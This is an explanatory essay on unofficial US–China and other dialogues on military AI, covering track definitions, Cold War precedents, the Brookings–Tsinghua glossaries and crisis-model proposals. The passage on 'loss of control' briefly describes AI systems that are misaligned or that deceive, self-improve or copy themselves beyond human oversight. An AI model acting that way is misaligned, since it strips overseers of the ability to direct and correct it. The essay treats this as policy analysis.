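# Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on military artificial intelligence: structure, aims and the role of the private sector

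## Official, semi-official and unofficial talks, and why they take up military AI

Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on military artificial intelligence are private meetings at which people from rival or partner countries discuss how armed forces develop, test and use AI. Topics include autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and decision-support systems, software that advises a commander (by proposing targets, for example) without acting itself. A convener, typically a think tank or a university, invites the participants, sets the agenda and usually raises the money. Governments also discuss military AI through official channels. The unofficial meetings run alongside those talks and are attractive because participants can say things that a delegation under instructions cannot.

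### Who attends, and whose words count

Track 1 is ordinary diplomacy, in which officials speak for their governments and what they say can commit their states. At a Track 1.5 meeting, officials take part in a private capacity alongside experts from outside government. A colonel or a foreign ministry desk officer can depart from the talking points and explore ideas without making any commitment. Track 2 excludes serving officials. Its participants are academics, think-tank researchers, retired officers and former ministers, most of whom know their government's position well but have no duty to defend it. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which has funded more than a hundred dialogue projects, defines the three tracks this way.

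The "private capacity" in which officials attend these talks is partly a fiction. IGCC's *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*, a University of California institute's account of a regional security forum, describes the officials at such meetings as only "nominally" unofficial, and that forum also includes uniformed military officers. An officer who speaks there still has a career to think of, and listeners from the other side will reasonably assume that the remark reflects something in the ministry. But because the remark is unofficial, neither government can later hold the other to it.

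Even specialists define the tracks differently. The scholarly study *Regional Security Dialogues in Europe and in Asia* classifies meetings that officials attend in an unofficial capacity as Track 2. In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Kaye (2005) requires only that participants have some access to policymakers, and acknowledges that this is close to what others call "track one and a half". The participant list is a better guide to the nature of a meeting than its track number, but it may not be available because many such meetings follow the Chatham House Rule. Under this rule, participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended.

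Unofficial diplomacy existed before anyone called it "track two diplomacy". Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, put the term into print in 1981, in a magazine article he wrote with the psychiatrist William D. Davidson, as he recalls in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy*. Peter Jones, a former official who runs such dialogues himself, says in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that the term simply distinguished unofficial attempts to settle differences from official diplomacy, or track one. Montville wanted his colleagues to take these talks seriously and had reason to think they would not. American suspicion of private citizens who deal with foreign governments goes back at least to the Logan Act of 1799, which makes some unauthorised dealings of that kind a crime. Jones regrets the word "diplomacy", because the participants are not diplomats and cannot stand in for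 them. Montville likewise wrote, in a 1987 definition that he quotes in *Track Two Diplomacy*, that the unofficial track is in no way a substitute for the official one.

The best-known Cold War precedent is the Pugwash conferences. In 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet about the danger of thermonuclear weapons, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The basic rule of the conferences was that everyone took part as an individual. Pugwash's own history, in the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits the meetings with a background role in several treaties, from the Partial Test Ban of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The chemical weapons workshops are particularly relevant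 to AI because they included industry experts alongside official negotiators and academics. In 1987 Pugwash also helped to arrange the first visit by Western chemical weapons specialists to an Eastern bloc chemical production complex. These talks are a precedent for involving industry, although foreign specialists can physically visit a chemical plant, and AI is harder to inspect that way.

### How an idea reaches a government

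A good conversation between professors does not change policy by itself. Its effects must spread from the participants to other groups, practices or policies, a process researchers call "transfer" (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023, *Track 2 Dialogues*).

Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues let experts test ideas that no official wants to endorse yet. For example, an expert might propose that each country warn the other before it sends an autonomous ship into disputed waters. Experts from the other country explain which parts their navy would find tolerable and which unreasonable, and their feedback improves the proposal. Jennifer Staats of USIP describes this as feedback on "trial balloon" ideas. After the talks, participants brief officials at home, send memos and write opinion pieces. Kaye found that in the Middle East and South Asia the briefing usually ran through personal connections,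 because neither region had a formal channel for it. Now and then a participant takes a government post some years later and brings the idea along.

Governments ultimately adopt, ignore or disown the ideas that come out of unofficial talks. The Oslo Accords of 1993 are a famous case of adoption. They grew out of a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative, which became an official negotiation between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, recalls in his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he more than once had the State Department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a Track 2 initiative. He warmed to the method after leaving office, and in 2011 he sponsored a meeting of an India–Pakistan nuclear dialogue at Stanford. Its recently retired participants seemed to him eager to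 explore ideas they had been unable to pursue in office.

Kaye divides the process into three stages. Participants learn to think about security differently, they adapt imported ideas to local conditions, and the ideas pass into official policy. Few of the regional dialogues she studied reached the last stage, and even the first can backfire. One Israeli participant came away from an unofficial meeting with a Syrian convinced that the gap between the two sides was unbridgeable, which he had not believed before. In a later study, *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Kaye judged the South Asian dialogues somewhat more effective than the Middle Eastern ones, where the lack of progress in official Arab–Israeli talks also held back the unofficial ones. Track 2 dialogues may therefore be a poor substitute for official talks where these are lacking.

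The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles, is the strongest case on record of ideas passing from unofficial talks into official policy, yet even there the transfer is hard to prove. American scientists had come to think such defences were dangerous. The cheapest way to counter them is to build more warheads, and in a crisis they give an advantage to the side that strikes first, because its defences then have to stop only a weakened reply. According to von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, the scientists presented a version of this argument to Soviet scientists in 1964 and proposed a treaty. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, concludes that Pugwash and a smaller US–Soviet study group that grew out of it brought about a radical change in Moscow's position, and that the large conferences could not have done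 so without the small group.

Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, examines the same history and is less sure. There is good evidence that the Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. It is much harder to show that the scientists then changed their leaders' minds, because little evidence survives of what advice the leaders received. The leaders may have decided for themselves that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up nothing by agreeing to a treaty against it. Rani considers this about as likely as the scientists' warnings having been crucial, though she still accepts Pugwash as a probable success. The evidence on the most celebrated case is still mixed after decades of archival work, so claims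 about what last year's AI dialogue achieved deserve some caution.

### Confidence-building measures, and what AI does to them

Many of the useful proposals that governments can take from a military dialogue fall short of a treaty. One kind is the confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a state's conduct easier for others to predict and interpret. It aims only to keep a war from starting by accident or misunderstanding, and it can leave every weapon in place, whereas arms control requires a state to give something up.

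The hotline of June 1963 is the classic example. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war over missiles in Cuba the previous October, and wanted a link that worked in minutes instead of hours. The first hotline was a teleprinter link that ended in the Pentagon, not a red telephone in the Oval Office. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments chose text because a telephone call would have depended on rapid translation, while a written message gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the two sides used the link almost two dozen times, including to clarify American fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have taken as hostile.

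The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with US and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed each other on the high seas. Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical nature of the talks and the limited political attention they drew. The agreement set rules against dangerous manoeuvres and provided for regular consultation, which became an annual review.

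The review was the part that lasted. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy counted six Soviet violations in eight days around a single ship, the USS *Harlan County*. The Navy's leaders considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed for such complaints, and the delegation went, though it declined the lavish social programme. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, tells this story and quotes Navy Secretary John Lehman, who said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

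Neither measure required anyone to reveal how good their weapons were, and breaches of the naval rules were easy to observe. After a near miss, a captain can record the time, the distance and the other ship's name.

With software, there is much less to write down. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but two drones that look identical may run very different programs, and an update can change what either does overnight. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that as military capability shifts into software, leaders could find it harder to judge relative strength and so miscalculate more easily. They allow that AI could instead make strength easier to judge, if it makes intelligence agencies much better at seeing what rivals have. They also point out that if an autonomous vehicle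 fires on another country's forces, the victims cannot easily tell whether a leader meant it as a signal or a program did something its commander never wanted.

Private firms lead AI innovation, which makes it harder to judge how advanced any given state is, as Romansky (2025) observes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*. Many of the systems are dual-use, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer built one for military or civilian use. Some are opaque even to their own developers. Romansky separates measures that deal with capabilities, such as data exchanges and verification agreements, from measures that deal with behaviour, such as hotlines and structured dialogues. Software weakens the capability measures most, while a hotline works as well as before if whoever answers can find out what the system was supposed to do.

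This is partly why participants keep returning to testing and evaluation, the checks that show whether a system works as intended before and after it enters service. An outsider who cannot inspect a system's code can still ask how its owner tested it. Horowitz and Scharre fear that militaries will cut these checks short because each suspects the others of doing so. They suggest that states talk publicly about the importance of testing, be more open about their testing procedures and work towards common standards.

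### What talks that commit nobody can do

Horowitz and Scharre count Track 2 dialogues on military AI among the confidence-building measures already under way. They argue that a government risks little when its experts meet an adversary's, because the participants hold no office and nothing they say obliges a state to do anything. Even misleading statements do little damage, they say, because everyone expects an academic's remarks to stray from official policy. Because the talks are not binding, they also cannot restrain a state, which limits their benefit. They can still build trust between experts and let them explore forms of cooperation before anyone has to sign an agreement, and some of those experts may later enter government.

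A professor's account of how the navy tests its drones is weak evidence about the navy if it need not match what the navy does. An admiral who ran the programme until last year is a better source, and so is the engineer who wrote the tests.

Calling unofficial talks "low risk" also needs a qualification. Shultz feared that freelancers would confuse other governments about the US position, not that they would bind the United States, and he thought that projects which overreached had done real damage. CIPS's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) reports that some governments have made a similar complaint about intrusion on official policymaking. Even participants who promise nothing cannot take back information once they have shared it, which gives force to the objection that better testing helps an adversary. A company that fears being known as a maker of killer robots has its own reason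 not to take part.

The most modest aim of a dialogue is a shared vocabulary. Horowitz and Scharre attribute the weakness of international norms for cyber operations partly to a failure to agree on basic definitions, and Romansky describes official AI talks in which delegates discuss definitions with little or no success. Experts with no national position to protect can at least find out whether two delegations mean the same thing by "human control", and the US–China dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has taken up work of this sort. Unofficial talks have a fair record in building this kind of shared understanding. Kaye reports that few people in the Middle East or South Asia knew the basic concepts of arms control before the 1990s, but that by 2005 both regions had large communities who did, which she credits to unofficial dialogues.

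A more demanding aim is to learn about each other's practices, such as who approves a system, what tests it must pass and what the operator sees on the screen. Kaye's examples of learning mostly concern fears and intentions. An Israeli academic who met Iranians, for instance, came to feel that their fear of an Israeli attack sounded genuine. A retired ambassador can convey such fears, but explaining test procedures requires people who have run tests, and for much of modern AI those people work at companies.

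Other dialogues aim to write proposals for governments. Fisher and colleagues call these outcome-focused and contrast them with dialogues that mainly build relationships. In a survey of projects that USIP had funded, just over 30 percent were outcome-focused and more than half mainly built relationships. The two aims favour different levels of official involvement. Officials help with a proposal because they know what their ministry could accept, but Staats of USIP notes that people sometimes talk more openly when no official is present.

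The remaining aim is to keep a channel open when official ones close. Staats considers this perhaps the most important strength of Track 1.5. These channels can close too. A US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy, which NTI's *Risky Business* presents as a model of frank exchange, brought serving officials and officers together with think-tank experts from 2004 until it ended in 2019. Such channels also take years to build. Rani writes that when the first Pugwash conference met, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other, and that they had been talking for seven years before the argument about missile defence began to have an effect.

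## The US-China dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing convene a Track 2 dialogue between American and Chinese experts on artificial intelligence and national security. The first round took place in October 2019, the year a separate US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy ended. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026, or about two a year. The dialogue continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president.

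### Members, money and discretion

The teams meet in neutral countries. Rounds 9, 12 and 14 took place in Munich, each in February, and round 13 took place in Dubai. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists two funders, neither of them a government or an AI company: the Berggruen Institute, a private think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

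John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, first led the American and Chinese sides. Xu (2025) reported in China Daily that by January 2025 Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon until 2023, was leading the American delegation. Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke alongside Kahl in Dubai, and Xiao Qian, its deputy director, has joined the Americans in presenting the dialogue's work publicly. Because of their careers, Allen, Fu and Kahl know which officials to brief at home.

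The conveners name only a few of the dialogue's participants. More than 30 people took part in Dubai, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), and more than 40 in Munich three months later. Those named are former officials, academics and think-tank researchers. Two of the Chinese experts, Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying, spoke at a public webinar in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025). None of these accounts identifies a serving official as a participant, which fits the Track 2 label, and none identifies anyone from a technology company. The unnamed participants in Munich may still have included one or two company engineers.

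A dialogue without companies lacks many of the people who have tested modern AI. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, stresses in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that no state has a monopoly on the technology.

The conveners keep the proceedings private, partly because, according to Brookings, discretion could help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. After a round, CISS publishes a summary of a paragraph or two. The one for February 2026, Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026), lists topics including "loss of control", the ranking of AI risks and misuse by non-state actors, but not who disagreed with whom, or about what. Outsiders have to judge the dialogue mostly by the glossaries and signed papers that its members publish.

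The teams initially wanted to see whether they could better understand how each country decides to use AI in national security systems and whether they could agree on limits. After five years, Brookings reported that they had reached several shared understandings. They held that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain), and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also held that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that the two presidents endorsed in November 2024.

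Brookings also credits the dialogue with dispelling myths about each side's approach, but does not name any. The shared principles are sound but very general. For example, two armed forces can both accept "appropriate" human oversight yet give their operators very different amounts of time, information and authority.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams dealt with vague words by writing down what each side means by them. They set up a working group on terminology, and by February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. The two sides had reached "joint interpretation" on 25 of these, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. A year later, at the ninth round, the teams discussed a first batch of six: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons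 systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction.

In Munich, the teams compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had issued. According to Brookings, they deliberately did not look for the lowest common denominator. Each side then published its own glossary instead of joint definitions, whatever "joint interpretation" had meant in 2023. The American glossary, Brookings (2024), came out in August and draws heavily on Pentagon documents, though its compilers stress that none of the definitions is official. The first Chinese glossary is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

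There is a good case for keeping separate US and Chinese definitions. A single definition that both sides could sign would probably have to be loose, and each would still interpret it in its own way. Two accurate definitions make the disagreement clear. Academics also have no authority to change the Pentagon's terms.

The entries on autonomous weapons show the benefit. The Americans use the Pentagon's definition, which is broad enough to include weapons that an operator can override. The Chinese glossary, in Tsinghua CISS's Chinese-language edition, quotes a paper that Beijing submitted to United Nations talks in 2022. In it, Beijing proposes that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It also argues that autonomy in some steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance, need not lead to indiscriminate killing. An American who had only the Pentagon's definition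 in mind could hear a Chinese delegate support a ban and think China was promising much more than it was.

The glossaries are limited because they describe declared doctrine rather than practice. When a definition comes from a published government document, a patient reader with a translator could also have found it without travelling to Munich. Meeting still helps, because each team can tell the other which documents matter and answer questions about them.

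For the second batch, the two sides put forward 20 risk-related terms at the twelfth round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans published their nine definitions in March, some with numerical thresholds. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. For an existential risk, the same percentages apply to the whole world. These thresholds are debatable, since an event that harmed 15 percent of a population would strike most people as a catastrophe, but they make the definitions easier to debate usefully than vague wording would.

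### What "loss of control" would mean in a crisis

In January 2026 both sides published definitions of "loss of control", and here the difference could matter a great deal.

The American definition, from Brookings, describes a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". This may happen because the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its makers wanted, or because it can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. Misalignment is only a possible cause, and the criterion is whether people can still direct and oversee the system.

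The Chinese team had less to draw on. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control, and people generally define control first and treat anything short of it as a loss. The definition that Tsinghua CISS settled on covers two cases. In the first, people cannot effectively oversee the system or intervene, which is close to the American version. In the second, the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", even if people can still stop it.

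Suppose a patrol drone misidentifies a ship near a disputed reef, leaves its assigned route and dives towards the ship. The operator notices and calls the drone back within a minute. Read literally, the Chinese definition makes this a loss of control, because the drone did something nobody intended. The operator could direct the drone throughout, so control was never lost under the American definition.

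Now the two governments have to talk about it. If the drone is Chinese, Beijing might report that it briefly lost control of an aircraft. An American officer could take this to mean that the drone is still out of control and nobody can stop it, and might decide to shoot down the next drone that comes close.

The reverse case, in which the drone is American, is worse. To reassure China, US officials might say, truthfully by their own definition, that they never lost control of it. A Chinese officer could take this as an admission that the drone's commanders intended the dive as a threat.

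The same problem could arise away from the battlefield. Tsinghua CISS also uses "loss of control" to cover losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which a model can learn from its training data. Many American experts would call that misuse or proliferation. If an official proposed talks on "loss of control", the other delegation might bring different specialists.

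A glossary could help whoever drafts a hotline procedure avoid the phrase and ask two separate questions instead: did the system do what you intended, and can you stop it now? A glossary cannot ensure that an officer will remember the distinction under pressure.

### A model of how a crisis unfolds

The dialogue's members have also tried to work out which accidents deserve attention first. In November 2025 two Americans and two Chinese published a joint paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in which Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, proposed a model and the other three criticised it. Her model divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

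A crisis can begin with a technical failure or with a government's decision. Sisson lists three kinds of failure: an error in the model that engineers can identify, an error they cannot identify, and a signal distorted by natural causes, including those in space. She also lists four kinds of use by governments: disruption (flooding a network with data, for instance) and destruction, each of which may be either deliberate or the result of an accident or an unauthorised act.

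Other states see only the action, meaning what a military platform does, and then its effects on people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. In the response phase, the injured state may limit the damage at home, fight the military it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it uses AI-enabled platforms to do so, these can also fail or provoke another state, and the cycle starts again.

A reconnaissance drone could lose its position when a solar storm distorts its signals, cross a border and collide with a fighter. The country that lost the fighter might then jam every drone in the area, and one of them, cut off from its operator, might do something its designers had not planned for. All this could happen before anyone had chosen to attack. The country that sent the reconnaissance drone may be able to find out from its own records that the storm was to blame, but the other country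 would have only a wrecked fighter and would have to guess at the motive.

A government that knows from testing how its drone behaves when it loses signal can explain the collision sooner, and a rival that already knows something about those tests has more reason to believe the explanation.

The American glossary has an entry for the point at which such a crisis gets out of control. A malfunction is one way to reach that point, but a crisis can also reach it when every machine is working as designed, because Brookings includes situations in which governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate matters, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

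Sisson uses the model to ask what two governments should try to govern first, and offers three ways to rank the candidates. The first is risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects, but there is no accepted method for estimating the probability of an AI-powered crisis. The second is volume, the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a given type of system could start a crisis. This count will be incomplete because some scenarios are unforeseeable. The third is time, or how soon a technology will be ready for military use, which depends on forecasts that analysts must keep revising. States can combine any of these with the expected harm to civilians.

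The choice of method would change the agenda. AI in nuclear command might come first if the ranking considered only seriousness, while reconnaissance drones could well come first if it considered volume and time, because they encounter foreign forces in many more situations and are closer to everyday use. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method over the others, but she wants the two sides to agree on one and thinks the uncertainty does not justify delaying the conversation.

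The model contains no information about any real weapon, which is probably why experts from rival countries could publish a discussion of it. In her closing comment, Sisson says she meant the model to be useful, not to prove or predict anything. She complains that much of the debate is either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to act on. People from two militaries can use her model to organize examples, which they have to supply themselves.

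### Testing principles, but not code

In his reply, Kahl considers what the two governments could do, and first explains why cooperation is hard. Past attempts at arms control for dual-use technology suggest that states find it hardest to cooperate when they cannot tell military uses from civilian ones. AI has what he calls a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military uses, such as hacking tools, is also found in civilian networks, and it is hard to tell whether even a plainly military drone or satellite runs AI.

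An inspector could settle the matter by looking inside the system, but would also learn how to defeat it. Kahl argues that the transparency needed to check an agreement may create real or perceived vulnerabilities and fears of espionage, which may keep one or both sides from taking part.

He therefore looks for steps that need little or no inspection. He suggests that the two countries notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and share the safety lessons afterwards. He also suggests requiring a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as aircraft interceptions. The two governments would also promise not to use AI to fake each other's official messages, and agree on ways to verify a voice or a text.

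The proposal most directly concerned with how countries develop and test military AI is to exchange testing and evaluation principles and processes, "not code", for surveillance, command and weapons systems. Excluding code is a limited loss because a trained model's behaviour depends on its data and learned parameters, so an outsider can learn more from test results than from the code. A navy could learn from an account of the process whether the other navy retests a drone after each software update, who can refuse approval, and whether the tests include jamming. The account would not show whether a particular drone had passed or whether anyone had followed the process.

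Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, agrees with much of Sisson's model but wants it to be more detailed. He proposes an error log that would classify problems such as faulty data and disconnected sensors by type. Regular reports would record unexplained cases in which a system's decision departed sharply from what its operators expected. His examples are an autonomous drone that misidentifies a target and a missile defence system that fails to recognise an incoming threat. Over time, the log might show which failures come from the model and which from its surroundings. It would also give the other side valuable intelligence, and Sun does not say whether either military would share its log with anyone.

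He takes a firmer position on ranking than Sisson does. He thinks the probabilities cannot yet be calculated because there is too little data on real failures in military use. He considers ranking by maturity the most practical method, although it could miss an immature technology that is suddenly put into service. He would start with the systems closest to deployment and monitor the rest.

Sun would require a human to approve or closely supervise decisions in nuclear command and in the identification of targets for lethal attack, but would allow more autonomy in some logistics and surveillance. He adds that the human role in many systems is only formal approval or "symbolic oversight". If the Chinese or US military claims that humans control a system, it should be able to show that they actually do.

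It is unclear how far Chinese participants would go to supply such evidence. In the joint paper, Sun suggested advance notice of deployments and reports after operations, which is at least as demanding as anything on Kahl's list. In his more cautious essay in the 2026 volume by Xiao and colleagues, he advises the two countries to build on the military principles they already share and not to rush into "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". That warning would seem to cover an exchange of testing processes. He does think scholars and retired officers can keep discussing risk assessment and crisis decisions while governments hold back.

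In her reply, Xiao Qian describes the AI rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and concludes that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward. She proposes that each side identify the areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding them, and work on safety principles and best practices in the remaining areas.

### The proposals of September 2026

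Sisson returned to the subject in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting of the US and Chinese presidents in Washington. Her counterpart this time was Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings published their two papers in *Advancing human control of military AI*, and Reuters described them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which ran in The Straits Times.

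In her paper on cyberattacks, Sisson argues that only humans should have authority to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. This uncertainty belongs to the hidden first phase of her crisis model, with minutes to decide and nuclear forces at stake.

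Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the term to justify different degrees of autonomy.

The glossary teams had chosen not to write a shared definition. The two approaches can complement each other, since parallel definitions show where the two sides differ and a negotiated one would try to resolve those differences. The American glossary already has a candidate, in which Brookings lists three parts of meaningful human control: operators make informed and conscious decisions about the use of weapons, they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed for effective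 control. If governments adopted a similar definition, they would be accepting that they cannot claim human control over a weapon they have not properly tested.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI. He worries that defensive systems could respond to each other faster than people can intervene. One country's software might react to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

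The existing US–China crisis line gives reason to doubt this. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, points out that Chinese officials did not take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response. That can take days, she says, but Jiang's scenario allows only minutes.

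A new line would change little unless the officer who answers is allowed to speak without waiting for approval from above. "We are investigating" is the easiest message to authorise in advance, and it might be enough to gain time. Even so, the balloon case suggests that the obstacle is the chain of command, over which a technical proposal from two scholars has little influence.

By the time of the Reuters report, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. In Beijing, one department of the foreign ministry handles AI together with nuclear weapons and missiles, so it is the obvious first recipient for ideas from the dialogue. In Washington, several bodies could receive them first, because the subject is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

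### Interest without trust

Edelman and Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and has also taken part for seven years, discussed the dialogue's record in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Edelman said in Brookings' *From Geneva* that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. The two governments do not trust each other on AI, but both fear that AI could lead them into a war neither wants. Xiao had put trust first. The dialogue has lasted through years of often bad relations, which supports Edelman's view, at least on what it takes to keep people talking. Xiao may still be right about harder steps, such as telling a rival how one's weapons fail, which require much more trust than meeting does.

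Hass described the dialogue's progress as "jagged", meaning that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then the work suddenly becomes more productive. That is believable, but it makes the dialogue hard to evaluate, because its members can always say that a poor round will lead to progress later.

Hass had heard people inside and outside government doubt that private experts could advance such talks at all. Edelman, who has worked in government, began with the usual case for Track 2, that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He added that officials lack the time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, and depend on others to do that work and to suggest directions they might not have thought of. He hoped that Track 2 contributes better ideas than governments would otherwise have, but did not claim that it has better access than official talks.

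Both men have an obvious stake in the answer. Still, the glossaries make the argument about time persuasive, since it is hard to imagine a busy ministry spending months on two meanings of "loss of control". Deniability is less clearly a benefit, because it lets governments forget an idea as well as consider it without embarrassment.

Interest without trust may also explain why the agenda has shifted. The six terms of February 2024 were almost all about weapons. In Dubai, the teams ran scenario exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Three months later in Munich, they discussed biological security and how to keep advanced AI aligned with human intentions. The signed papers still focus on military systems, but much of the time in meetings now goes to dangers both countries face, which are easier to discuss because neither side has to explain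 how it tests its own weapons.

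## Did unofficial talks bring about the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to USIP. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the unofficial talks around 2020. He said in September 2026, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". This is about the strongest claim anyone makes for the US–China dialogues on military AI.

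Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said at a webinar in January 2025 that human control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged as a point of agreement in the unofficial talks, and that his team was proud to see the presidents endorse it (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). He did not say that the talks had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to pay for the dialogue, did trace the presidents' agreement to the glossary work that the two teams published in August 2024. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were already working on it before the glossary work came out.

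### The order of events

The unofficial talks began before the 2024 statement. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalls that Brookings proposed the dialogue after a session on AI at Tsinghua's peace forum in July 2019. The nuclear question came up early. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the dialogue about accidents that could have happened to either country. Her first set included one on AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and found that it was.

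Officials took up the idea publicly in June 2023, when Sullivan said in a speech that the United States would seek a global accord under which no AI program could authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, as reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Five months later, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Before the summit, experts told reporters that nuclear command could be a point of agreement, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, expected any deal with Beijing to be "low-hanging fruit".

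The official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the accounts of four people who were there. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

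Americans who have since spoken about the Geneva meeting disagree about what went wrong. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side took the mandate seriously, while the Chinese were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames the preparation. He says in a Brookings podcast that the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve.

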